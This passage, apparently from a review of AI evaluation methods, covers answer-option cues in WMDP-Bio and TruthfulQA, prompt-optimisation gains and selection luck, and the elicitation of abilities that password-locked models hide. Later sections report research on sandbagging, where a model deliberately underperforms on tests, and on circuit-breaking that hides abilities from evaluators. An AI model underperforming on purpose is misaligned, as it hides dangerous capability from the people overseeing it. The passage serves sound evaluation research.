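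where each probability depends on the question and on the tokens before it. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by n stops long answers from losing just because they contain more tokens. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 197 questions that make no sense without a visible list, such as those with "Both A and C" as an option, which left 1,076.

The filtered models scored around 34% on the 868 multiple-choice questions but about chance level on the cloze version. Test-taking skill may explain some of that difference. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked the filtered models by adjusting their internal activity until the models answered a small set of practice questions correctly. The attack worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice version but not on the cloze version. The researchers suspect it taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice questions,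 though they didn't test this directly.

The cloze format stops a model from using the fact that one option is longer than the other three, but the model may still give a phrase a high probability because it is common in ordinary text. The format may also miss knowledge that the model could use if it could compare the options.

### How long does a cleaned test stay clean?

O'Brien and colleagues chose their 868 questions by testing three models that are now old. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) tried a similar repair on 11,990 questions from Ukraine's exam for appeal-court judges. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options for each question, eight times in random order, and removed any question it got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 questions, with the question text hidden, Haiku scored 20.4%, which is below chance, but GPT-5.6 scored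 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%.

Before treating such scores as evidence of cues, Ovcharov subtracted the score each model would get just from preferring certain letters. The calculation multiplies how often the model picks each letter by how often that letter is correct, and adds up the four products. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% without the questions, but its letter preference alone would have given it 28.7%, because it chose A on 92% of the questions and A was correct on 29% of them. GPT-5.6 had almost no letter preference, and 26.5 points of its score remained after the subtraction.

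Most of the other models had little or nothing left after the correction. A cleaned test may therefore work for models about as strong as the one used to clean it but fail for a much stronger one. Ovcharov used legal questions and a single selecting model, while O'Brien and colleagues used three, so the size of the effect may not be the same on WMDP-Bio. Still, anyone who relies on the 868 questions should rerun the choices-only test on the model being assessed.

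Training a model can also reveal cues that prompting misses. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. One of the tests they used was GoldenSwag, a corrected version of the common-sense test on which choices-only prompts had done well. The corrections had lowered the scores from such prompts, as intended, but the trained model got 93% on GoldenSwag without the questions, compared with 87% on the uncorrected test.

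Rewriting the wrong options is not an easy fix either. When Ovcharov replaced them with correct answers to other legal questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy with the questions hidden fell from 38.6% to 16.8%. That is too low, because anyone who knows that a model's favourite option is usually wrong can use this as a cue. Options that only refer to numbered statements in the question, such as "i and iii", did work. On a set of 1,655 Swiss law questions with options of this kind, GPT-5.6 scored 22.8% without the questions, so it got nothing from the options.

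Chandak and colleagues prefer to drop the options. In "answer matching", the model writes its own answer and a second model checks whether it means the same as the reference answer. On hard mathematics problems, where software can check the answers independently, answer matching agreed almost perfectly with the true marks (0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.26 for multiple choice. Most of the errors in multiple choice came from giving credit to a model that could not produce the answer itself. This matters for a test of dangerous knowledge because someone who wants help with a weapon would not have a set of answer options to give the model.

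### TruthfulQA and its repair

Cues can make a model look more dangerous on WMDP-Bio and safer on TruthfulQA, a test of honesty. TruthfulQA (2021) tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, using 817 questions that people often get wrong because of a misconception or superstition. It was designed mainly for free answers but also has a multiple-choice version with one true answer and several false ones.

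Critics found that two tricks were enough to do well on this version with the questions hidden. The first, familiar from human test-takers, is to reject any option that implies another. For example, if one option says a song is about smoking weed and another says it is about smoking marijuana, both can be rejected. The second is to pick the odd one out, because the false options are often variations on one misconception. On a sample of 256 questions, a decision tree that combined the two tricks could in theory reach 79.6%, against 22.4% for random guessing. The critics later found a mistake in their labelling, so the true figure may be slightly lower. When they had a Gemini model judge the options, the tree scored 66.6%. GPT-4 had scored about 60% at its release, when it could see the questions.

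The flaw depends partly on how people run the test. In the original method, the evaluator calculated the probability of each answer separately, much as in the cloze version of WMDP-Bio, so the model never saw the options side by side. Later users began to show the model the whole list and ask for a letter, which lets it compare the options for cues to the answer.

TruthfulQA's creators responded with a binary version that pairs one true answer with one false answer, chosen to express the misconception and to match the true answer in form and length where possible. Models' scores on the old and new versions agreed closely, and nearly all the models did better on the new one. The creators argued that capable models should have done better on the old version if its extra options had been giving them useful clues. They concluded that past results were probably valid, but recommended the new version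 because future models might learn to exploit such clues.

This is reasonable evidence that the models weren't relying heavily on the tricks, but it can't exclude a moderate effect. On the new version, which has two options, a blind guess is right half the time, so a model that knows 60% of the answers can expect to score 60 + 20 = 80%. On the old version, if the tricks double the accuracy of its guesses from about 22% to 45%, it can expect 60 + 18 = 78%. The model would score higher on the new version even though it had exploited the tricks in the old one. Close agreement between the two sets of scores doesn't exclude a moderate effect either, because the scores would also agree if all the models gained similarly from the tricks.

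The binary version has cues of its own. Chandak and colleagues' trained model reached 83% on it without the questions. Some of this could be knowledge, because many of the options are complete statements, and a model that knows which statement is true can choose it without seeing the question. Namjoo and colleagues' audit avoids this problem by using only features of an answer's wording that carry no facts about the world. A simple statistical formula with six such features, including the answer's length, how much it hedges and how many negations it contains, still told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, where chance is 50%.

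Negation was by far the most useful feature, and Namjoo and colleagues point out that it may belong in the answers, since the true answer to a question about a popular misconception will often begin with "No". They argue that a general test of truthfulness should still not reveal so much through style. A model that had simply learned to contradict people would look honest on a test that did.

They removed the pairs that contributed most to the pattern, which left 476 of 790 and lowered the formula's accuracy to 52.2%. The ranking of 14 models hardly changed (a correlation of 0.915 between the two orderings, where 1 means identical). They also had a language model write 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the features typical of true ones. Programs trained to recognise truth on the full TruthfulQA often chose the false answer in these pairs, and one based on Llama 3.2 3B was right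 only 26.7% of the time. The same program trained on the 476 pairs was right 45.0% of the time, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

### Is success without the question a flaw?

All of this work treats a high choices-only score as a bad sign. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) offers the best challenge to that view. Two of the three researchers had helped introduce the choices-only prompt the year before. They ran 12 models on three tests, with and without the questions, and asked for step-by-step reasoning in half of the runs. Every model scored well above chance on the options alone. GPT-5, for instance, got 55.7% on ARC, a school science test.

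They then read 180 pieces of reasoning that three of the models had written while answering ARC questions they could not see. Some of the reasoning was as shallow as critics had feared, such as when one model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. But the models more often recalled facts about the options, ruled out options that were false whatever the question was, noticed what several options had in common, or tried to work out the missing question and then answer it. Shallow reasoning was more common in wrong answers than in right ones.

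When a model guessed the missing question and chose the right option, its guess meant the same as the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose the wrong option. On MMLU, a test of college subjects, the figures were 77% and 13%. No guess repeated the original wording, which makes memorisation less likely, although Balepur and colleagues could not rule it out. They conclude that choices-only accuracy is "an insufficient metric" for deciding that a test or a model is flawed.

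The main limit of the evidence, which the researchers acknowledge, is that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. They therefore treat the reasoning as "soft evidence", even though it passed three checks. In one check, the models mentioned obvious cues that the researchers had planted in the options. The line between good and bad strategies is also less clear than it sounds. Noticing that three options are non-renewable resources counts as a respectable strategy, but picking the one option that doesn't belong in a kitchen counts as a shallow one.

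Even so, the main point seems right, and it fits what happened to the cue-prone questions in WMDP-Bio when the biology was missing. For example, in a question from Ovcharov's exam about what a child under 14 may do without an adult, two options differ only in whether they refer to "minor" or "various" everyday transactions. Someone who knows the civil code can recognise the right phrase without seeing the question. Doing so takes some knowledge of the law, though it is hardly the reasoning the examiners wanted to test.

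Working out the missing question from the answer options is harder to classify, because it takes both some knowledge of the subject and skill in exploiting the format. That skill would be useless to a model that had to answer in its own words. A test of what a model knows about dangerous biology should count the facts the model recalls and exclude its skill at reconstructing questions, but a single accuracy figure combines them.

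Another reason not to treat a choices-only score as the amount of inflation in the ordinary score is that a model that can manage without the question may still use it when it is there. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) tested this with 820 common-sense questions arranged in pairs. Both questions in a pair had the same two options but different right answers, so a model that ignored the question could do no better than chance. The 12 models ranked in almost the same order as on the ordinary tests, with a rank agreement of about 0.9 out of 1, so no model had reached a high rank mainly by reading the options. But the order can stay the same even if every score is too high, so this is little evidence about whether a given model is above a fixed danger line.

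Choices-only prompts can also miss cues, so a low score from one doesn't prove that a test is free of them. Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B only the answer options from MMLU-Pro, a harder ten-option version of MMLU. The model scored 23% with prompting alone and 41% after they trained it.

The score is still useful for working out roughly how bad the problem could be. Suppose a model gets 80% on a four-option test, and 50% with the questions hidden. Assume the worst, that none of the 50% reflects knowledge and that the model falls back on cues whenever it doesn't know the answer. Assume also that the questions it knows are no more or less cue-prone than the others. If m is the share it knows, then

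0.80 = m + (1 − m) × 0.50, so m = 0.60.

If the same model guessed blindly instead of using cues, it would score 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 70%. Its choices-only score is 25 points above chance, but cues have added at most about 10 points to its real score, because they only help on questions it would otherwise have missed. If the choices-only successes came entirely from knowledge of the subject, cues would have added nothing. To find the actual gain, an evaluator would have to change the options and check which answers stay correct.

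## What has improved when an optimised prompt raises the score?

In prompt optimisation, a program tries hundreds of prompts and keeps whichever scores highest. Because it selects only on score, it may settle on an instruction such as "pick the longest option", which few evaluators would write on purpose. The method takes little compute because it doesn't change the model, and it raises scores on many tests, but it is difficult to work out why.

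### How a prompt optimiser works

Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, introduced an early method called ProTeGi. They used it to improve instructions for sorting texts into two classes, such as hate speech or not. An engineer writes a rough first prompt and supplies labelled examples. The program then repeats four steps, six times over:

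1. Run the current prompt on 64 examples and collect the mistakes.
2. Show a language model four mistakes at a time and ask for four reasons why the prompt could have caused them.
3. Ask for a rewritten prompt that fixes each problem, and for two paraphrases of each rewrite.
4. Score some of the new prompts on small random samples, spend more examples on those that are doing well, and keep the best four.

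Across four tasks, the resulting prompts scored 15.3% higher on average than the engineers' originals. Scores on separate test examples peaked after about three rounds. Pryzant and colleagues suggest that the search may then have begun to overfit, or fit the examples at hand instead of the task.

In one of their examples, the first prompt asked the model to detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around an AI system's protections. The model missed a message that asked for common child-grooming techniques, supposedly for a school project. The prompt was criticised for focusing too narrowly on jailbreaks, and the rewrite asked whether a message was about child grooming. That would have fixed the one mistake but made the prompt useless for everything else. The scoring step is meant to discard rewrites like this.

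*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer optimiser that gives the rewriting model much more information. It splits the available questions into a set for feedback and a set for selection. In each round, it runs one prompt on three feedback questions and shows the rewriting model the reasoning, the score and any explanation of the score, such as an error message or a list of documents that a search missed. The model then rewrites the prompt. If the new version does better on the same three questions, the optimiser scores it on the whole selection set and adds it to a pool of prompts.

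To choose which prompt to develop next, GEPA takes the prompts that have the top score on at least one selection question and drops any that another prompt matches or beats on every question. It then picks one of the rest at random, favouring prompts that have the top score on more questions. Always developing the prompt with the best average tends to get the search stuck on one approach. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

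Agrawal and colleagues then scored the winning prompts on a third set of questions. For GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, the average over six tests rose from 53.0% to 65.2%. The largest gain, from 38% to 69%, was on HotpotQA, whose questions need information from several documents.

### Four things that can raise the score

An optimised prompt can raise a score by removing an obstacle, adding knowledge, or suiting the quirks of the test or its grader. The higher score may also be due to luck in the selection of the prompt. The prompts below are invented.

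| Source of the gain | Line in the prompt | Why the score rises |
|---|---|---|
| Removed obstacle | "Answer every question and end with a single letter." | The model stops refusing, and the marking program can read its answers |
| Added knowledge | "In this lab's records, grade 3 means that a sample has spoiled." | Several questions depend on a fact that the model had no way of knowing |
| Fit to the test or grader | "Write at least 500 words and name three authorities." | The grader favours long answers with references |
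| Luck | "Kindly consider each question below." | The wording happened to do well on the sample used to choose it |

*Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of a removed obstacle. A question about planting and felling trees had the answer 91. The model worked this out and ended its reply with a sentence saying that Tom has 91 trees left after 10 years. The marking program took the last number in the reply, 10, as the answer and marked it wrong. The optimised prompt told the model to put its final answer prominently at the end, and the program marked its next reply correct.

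Agrawal and colleagues had GEPA search for prompts that lowered the score but still contained everything needed for the task. The search put trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins around the instruction on how to format the answer. GPT-5 mini's accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, fell from 76% to 10%. Most of its replies ended with the placeholder for the final answer, copied word for word. The model plainly hadn't lost mathematical ability, so a prompt that raised its accuracy from 10% back to 76% wouldn't have taught it any mathematics.

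GEPA is designed to add knowledge to prompts. Its standing instruction tells the rewriting model to find "niche and domain specific factual information" and include it. One HotpotQA prompt, written for the small model Qwen3 8B, contains the birth dates of two American football players. Facts like these can hardly help with new questions about other people.

Optimised prompts probably give the model a more useful description of the task. GPT-4.1 mini's starting prompt for the second search on HotpotQA included only an instruction to produce a query from a question and a summary. The optimised prompt added that the query should find whatever the first search had missed. Much of the gain may therefore have come from clarifying the task, which is closer to removing an obstacle than to teaching the model about the world.

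Knowledge probably mattered more when Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write low-level programs for an AMD chip. During the search, error messages triggered look-ups in technical manuals, and the rewriting model could add the retrieved information to the prompt. A single optimised prompt raised the programs' average use of the chip's capacity from 4.25% to 26.85%. GEPA had tuned the prompt on the same tasks, so some of the gain may not carry over to other tasks. Because the higher figure is for GPT-4o with a digest of the manuals, it is a fair estimate of what someone with the manuals and an optimiser could get, but it is a poor guide to what a beginner would get by asking GPT-4o directly.

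Removing an obstacle is often hard to tell from fitting the answer to the grader, since a prompt can do either by giving advice about how to write the answer. A useful test is whether a careful human marker would have given the credit anyway. In the trees example, a human would have accepted the first reply, so the optimised prompt corrected an error in the marking. If the grader's score rises but a human sees no improvement, the gain is test-wise. Some cases fall in between, such as a HotpotQA prompt that tells the model to answer "Medicare" instead of "Medicare cuts". Whether the longer answer was wrong or just untidy depends on the question.

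Trying the prompts on a different model can show whether the gain depends on quirks of the model they were tuned on. Prompts that GEPA had tuned entirely on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 mini itself. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on one model's quirks. But the tests and the marking stayed the same, so the prompts could still have been exploiting those.

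Gains were smaller on IFBench, where the optimisers never saw the kinds of instruction used in the final test. GPT-4.1 mini gained 4.9 points there and Qwen3 8B gained 1.7. With a variant of GEPA that merges successful prompts, Qwen3 8B scored 8.7 points lower than with the starting prompt. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the variant's poor results with this model to how they divided the search budget.

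### How much luck can add

Suppose an evaluator has 50 prompts that are all equally good, so that the model's true accuracy with each is 50%. The evaluator scores each prompt on 200 questions. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in one score, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.035, or about 3.5 points.

The highest of 50 independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 2.25 standard errors above the middle. The best prompt will therefore score around

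50 + 2.25 × 3.5 ≈ 58%.

The highest-scoring prompt looks 8 points better than it is, purely because the evaluator selected it for its score. The expected error would be about 5 points with ten prompts and more than 11 with a thousand. Adding questions reduces the error slowly, and halving it from 8 points would take 800 questions per prompt.

This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, as if every prompt had its own fresh set of 200 questions. In practice the prompts usually share the same questions, and the effect is smaller. Say that the model always gets 80 of the 200 right and always gets another 80 wrong, whatever the prompt, while the remaining 40 are coin flips. Its true accuracy is still 50%. But only the 40 uncertain questions can separate one prompt from another, so the chance differences between prompts have a standard deviation of

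√(40 × 0.25) / 200 = 0.016, or about 1.6 points,

and the winner looks only about 3.6 points too good. If every prompt produced exactly the same answers, picking the best would add nothing. (The shared questions may also be easier or harder than average, but that moves all the prompts together and doesn't affect which one wins.)

Real prompts do differ in quality, so the winner is usually better than average, just by less than it appears. Suppose the prompts' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points, and go back to independent errors of 3.5 points. The best of 50 would lead the average by about 9 points. The real share of that lead is

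2² / (2² + 3.5²) ≈ 0.25,

or roughly 2 points.

Scoring the winning prompt on fresh questions removes this bias, so luck in selection doesn't explain GEPA's reported gains. Pryzant and colleagues also used separate test examples, but they reported the best score among the final prompts on those examples, which reintroduces some of the bias. As a rough guide, if four prompts each had a true accuracy of 85% and made independent errors on 150 examples, the best score would be about 3 points too high. That is small compared with an average improvement of 15.3%, but it could matter when comparing two optimisers with similar scores.

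### Should evaluators optimise before comparing models?

Most benchmarks give every model the same prompt. Sadjoli and colleagues at Stanford and the software company SAP argue that this misleads anyone choosing a model for a product, because companies tune the prompt to the model they use. They tested five models from 2024, whose names they withheld, on three public tests and five sets of SAP's own business tasks. An optimiser rewrote the instructions separately for each model, using GPT-4o's critiques of the results.

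The rankings changed a great deal. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, Model D rose from 81.3% to 93.0% and overtook Model B, the initial leader, which rose from 85.0% to 89.7%. Sadjoli and colleagues compared whole rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orderings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The average over the eight tests was only 0.23.

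Some of that reshuffling is probably noise. On OpenbookQA, a science test, four of the five models started between 95.0% and 97.4%. With 500 questions, the standard error at that level is almost a point, so rerunning the test could change their order.

The fifth model, Model A, scored 66.4% on OpenbookQA with the ordinary prompt and 96.8% with the optimised one. It also scored 97.4% when the researchers kept the original instructions and added a few example questions with answers. Two different changes raised the score to nearly the same level, which suggests that the model already had the ability and that something about the ordinary prompt kept it from using it. If a fixed prompt lowered the score by 30 points on a test of dangerous knowledge, a hazardous model could look safe.

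Optimisation can also do harm. In one case the optimised prompt for MMLU didn't make clear that its sample questions were only examples, so Model E answered all of them before the real question. The marking program graded the first answer it found and marked the reply wrong, although the correct answer was at the end.

Two of the eight tests have problems. The published results for MMLU after optimisation are identical to those for GSM8K, which must be a copying error. On a database task with only 56 examples, the researchers used all 56 for the final test, including those they had used to tune the prompts. Leaving out both tests changes the average tau only slightly, to 0.25. GPT-4o guided the rewriting and also marked the answers on two of the business tasks, so some of the gains on those tasks may reflect its own biases.

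Sadjoli and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only two optimisation methods with one critic model, never repeated a run to see how much the results varied, and left out reasoning models. They also didn't check whether a prompt tuned for one model helps another. Their results are good evidence that a single fixed prompt can badly underrate a particular model, but weaker evidence about how often the true order of models changes.

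### Tuning a prompt to a grader

When another AI model marks the answers, the optimiser may learn what that grader scores highly. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Swiss law exam questions that call for written answers. The researchers used ProTeGi to tune prompts for four models, running it once per model with marks from a lenient grader, Qwen3-32B, and once with marks from a stricter one, DeepSeek-V3. They then swapped the graders and scored everything on 2,541 questions not used in the optimisation. The table shows the gain in points over the exam's original prompt.

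| Model answering | Tuned lenient, marked lenient | Tuned lenient, marked strict | Tuned strict, marked strict | Tuned strict, marked lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.45 | 7.17 | 3.40 | 2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.20 | 3.50 | 2.79 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.51 | 3.92 | 4.72 | 3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.74 | 12.06 | 5.97 | 5.77 |

Every prompt still helped after the swap, but to very different degrees. Prompts tuned to the strict grader kept 36% to 97% of their gain when the lenient grader marked the answers. Prompts tuned to the lenient grader did well with both graders, and for three of the four models they beat the strict-tuned prompts even when the strict grader did the marking. If the optimiser had mainly been learning each grader's scoring quirks, a prompt should have done best with the grader it was tuned to.

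Elganayni and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of criticism each grader gave. The strict grader mostly objected to material that answers should have left out, and the resulting prompts filled up with narrow rules. One rule covers certain tax provisions for general partnerships, which is of little use in a criminal law exam. The lenient grader mostly pointed out omissions, and its prompts describe general ways to organise a legal answer. This explanation is plausible, but the study has only two graders and one optimisation run per combination, so luck in a few searches could explain some of the pattern.

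If a gain remains when a second grader marks the answers, it can't come entirely from the first grader's quirks, though it could still come from quirks the two share. A second grader is a bit like the audit tests Koretz used to check gains in school exams, but it is a weaker check because both graders here are language models following the same marking instructions on the same questions.

Length is one possible shared quirk. Elganayni and colleagues read the ten answers whose marks had risen most, and all ten were longer than before. They judged that the new answers were also better, with more detailed and methodical legal analysis. In one case the new prompt removed an obstacle, because the original had restricted the choice of applicable law so much that the model couldn't reach the correct answer. But real improvements are easiest to find among the largest gains, so these ten answers are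 weak evidence about the thousands of smaller changes that make up most of the average.

Tuning to several graders at once didn't solve the problem. When the optimiser used the lowest mark from a panel, Qwen3-32B gained just 0.8 points on the panel's marks. The same prompt gained 1.0 with the lenient grader alone and lost 0.8 with the strict one. Elganayni and colleagues think the graders' conflicting criticisms cancelled out.

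### How much does the wording matter?

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measures how much each part of a test contributes to the variation in its scores. In the safety study, three AI graders judged whether each of 141 replies from four models was safe, using five wordings of the grading instructions, three temperatures (settings for how random a model's output is) and eight repetitions, for a total of 50,760 judgements.

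The largest source of variation, at 44%, was disagreement between graders about which particular replies were safe. Temperature and the wording of the instructions to the grader (not to the model under test) each accounted for less than 5%. These shares are approximate, since a different statistical model put the graders' disagreement at 87%, but the ranking of the sources stayed the same. When Messing varied the question prompts on MMLU, which needs no grader, wording accounted for only 0.5% of the variation.

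These small shares seem inconsistent with Model A's 30-point jump, or with a 2024 study Messing cites in which formatting choices alone moved accuracy by up to 76 points. The likely explanation is that a language model wrote Messing's alternative wordings as close paraphrases of one another. Messing therefore treats the estimates for wording as a lower bound. Close paraphrases seldom break the answer format or change the task. An optimiser looks for the rare wording that makes a large difference, and such a wording can exist even when average sensitivity is low.

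Messing also extends the calculation about luck to every choice a developer can make. Someone who tries K set-ups and reports the best can expect to inflate the score by

E[max(Z<sub>1</sub>, …, Z<sub>K</sub>)] × σ,

where the first term is the expected highest of K draws from a standard bell curve and σ is the spread in scores that comes from the choice of set-up. In a simulation of a task rated from 1 to 5, trying ten set-ups added 0.26 points to the rating. Averaging over eight wordings with one grader reduced this advantage by only 12%. Three graders and a single wording reduced it by 30%, and three graders with five wordings by 46%. On tasks like this, an evaluator with a limited budget should add graders before adding prompts.

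### Best, average or fixed prompt?

An evaluator who has tried many prompts must decide which score to report. The choice can reverse a comparison, as in this invented example.

| | Fixed prompt | Average over natural prompts | Best prompt found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60% | 58% | 63% |
| Model Y | 45% | 55% | 72% |

Model X is ahead on the first two measures and Model Y on the third. If the danger threshold were 65%, only the best-prompt score would cross it.

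All three figures can be correct because they are based on different definitions of ability. Jo and Wilson split a score into ability, noise and shifts caused by factors such as wording. The data can't separate ability from these shifts without a further assumption, so they assume that the shifts from wording average to zero over the natural ways of phrasing a question. This makes ability equal to the average score over natural prompts, so Model Y's ability is 55%. The fixed prompt then understates it by 10 points, and the best prompt overstates it by 17.

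Reporting the best prompt instead implicitly defines ability as what the model can do when nothing in the wording holds it back. Every shift is then zero or negative. Model Y's ability is at least 72%, and the average is too low because it includes prompts that hinder the model. Using a fixed prompt makes the wording part of the task, so ability means success under that one instruction, and results from other prompts are irrelevant.

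Each target has practical problems. To compute the average, someone has to decide which prompts count as natural. Jo and Wilson point out that test-writers normally supply one phrasing per question, and that the same people tend to write all of them, so their habits don't cancel out. Generating rephrasings helps, but nobody knows the true range of ways people would ask. A fixed prompt takes little work and is easy to repeat, but it can fail badly for a particular model, as it did for Model A.

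Evaluators need to limit what a prompt may contain, because otherwise the highest-scoring prompt would be a list of the answers. The best prompt they find also depends on how long they search. Even after a fair test on new questions, a better prompt may exist.

Jo and Wilson recommend that evaluators publish a short "Evaluation Card" stating what a higher score should mean and which conditions they averaged over or held fixed. For a safety test, the right choice depends on who will write the prompts. A fixed prompt suits a developer who wants to compare one version of a model with the next. An average over many prompts suits a claim about ordinary users, if the prompts resemble theirs, but it can be badly misleading for a claim about determined attackers. If a model succeeds 10% of the time with 19 prompts and 90% of the time with a twentieth, its average is 14%, but an attacker who finds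 the twentieth prompt can get a 90% success rate.

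## Does further training reveal an ability or teach it?

Rewording a prompt doesn't change the model, so unless the prompt contains the answers, any ability it brings out was already there. Further training does change the model, so a higher score afterward could have several causes. The training may have stopped the model from making mistakes on questions it could already answer, as a good prompt does, but it may also have taught the model new answers or got it used to the test's format.

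Evaluators train models before testing them because prompting misses some abilities. They usually use fine-tuning, which continues a finished model's training on a small set of examples. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) mentions that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the ability itself. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary isn't. Training examples raise the same problem, since a handful is more like the request and a few million are more like the dictionary.

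### Models that hide an ability by design

To check whether fine-tuning reveals hidden abilities, researchers need a model with a hidden ability they already know about. Greenblatt and colleagues built such models by training a strong model to reproduce good answers when a question included a password, and a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. Testers can then try to restore the password-locked model's performance without the password, and compare the result with its score when the password is present to see how much of the hidden ability they recovered.

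On tasks that need a long answer, such as writing a program or solving a mathematics problem, fine-tuning on one good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Using 512 examples was not much better than four. The multiple-choice test MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives a model much less to learn from than a full solution.

Training on one program can't teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the ability. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) supports this reasoning with experiments on small models and artificial tasks, in which a model learned a new task faster if it already had a closely related ability.

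The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a fairly weak model. The locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but below their own scores with the password, however many examples were used. The researchers think this weakens Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. A model stronger than its demonstrators could still have abilities that such training had not revealed.

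They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a reward when it succeeds. This requires a way to recognise right answers but no examples of them. It recovered most of the hidden programming ability, provided that the locked model sometimes wrote a correct program. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a very weak model and so produced few correct solutions to reward.

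### A gain larger than what was hidden

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested fine-tuning under harder conditions in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, two of which had a password lock to simulate sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. A second team had to identify those two. It classified one model correctly using prompts, transcripts and measurements of internal activity, and two models correctly once it was allowed to train the models.

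Fine-tuning on a single correct transcript from the test in question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. One of them, Oak, was sandbagging only on hacking exercises. The second team had no time to set up training on those, so the researchers did it after the contest. But this training also raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging.

| Model | Test | Gain from the password | Gain from one transcript |
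|---|---|---|---|
| Oak (sandbagging) | Hacking exercises | 13 points | About 35 points |
| Baobab (not sandbagging) | Graduate-level science | No lock | 10 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B (not sandbagging) | Reasoning problems | No lock | 10 points |

The second team wrongly continued to suspect Baobab because of its gain. Oak's gain was nearly three times what the lock had hidden. The transcript came from a stronger model, Claude, so it may also have shown Oak how to use the tools. Luck may have added slightly to the gain, because the method keeps whichever training checkpoint scores highest on the test.

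One example usually can't teach a model much, but tic-tac-toe was an exception. A single transcript raised most of the models' scores to nearly 100%, because the computer opponent always gave the same replies and a model could win every game by repeating the moves it had seen. A tester who saw only the scores might have concluded that the models had been hiding an ability to play well.

Scores on other tests can show whether a model has only learned a trick for one test. Cedar, the other sandbagging model, improved on many tests after training on an example from just one of them, but training on tic-tac-toe barely improved its other scores. This carry-over suggests that a gain is not specific to one test, but it doesn't show that a model was sandbagging. Llama 3.1 8B gained as much on the reasoning problems from a programming example as from a reasoning example.

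### Restoring an ability without training

Another way to rule out teaching is to use a method that can't convey answers. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared several methods, including prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which adjusts the numbers inside a model while it answers. They found that prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities but steering could not. Only fine-tuning worked for writing code, and it was the method they recommended.

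A 2026 follow-up overturned part of the verdict on steering. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, used a different kind of edit on eleven password-locked models. On multiple-choice science questions it recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores, compared with 90% to 103% for fine-tuning. (A figure above 100% means that the model did slightly better than it had with the password.)

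The edit is the same for every question, so it can't contain the answers. Le and colleagues derived it from school science questions and used it to restore hidden answers about hazardous biology. Random edits recovered almost nothing. These results are better evidence that the knowledge was already in the model than a small number of training examples can give.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, reported a similar result from disabling parts of a model. They gave four models an incentive to answer MMLU questions wrongly, then disabled selected attention heads, the components that pass information between different parts of a text. The gain in accuracy varied between models, but it was always larger than the average from disabling the same number of heads at random. Disabling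 the selected heads in models that were answering honestly lowered their accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points.

Neither steering nor fine-tuning recovers everything. Le and colleagues also tested models with a second layer of protection called circuit-breaking, which scrambles the internal activity that an unwanted answer depends on. Their steering edit failed on these models, and fine-tuning recovered no more than 19% of the gap. With the password, the models still scored within four points of their original level, so an evaluator without it could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the ability was gone.

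Le and colleagues measured the edit's effect on one of Hofstätter and colleagues' circuit-broken models. The edit seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they looked only at which answer letter the model preferred. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the edit recovered only 35% of the gap in a usable form. Someone who wanted instructions from this model would have got much less than the multiple-choice score suggests.

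### Why natural underperformance may be harder to undo

Password locks may be unusually easy to break. Researchers normally add them by fine-tuning a model that already has the ability, and changes made this late tend to be shallow. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on very small models that learned to apply sequences of simple functions. Models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that got it later.

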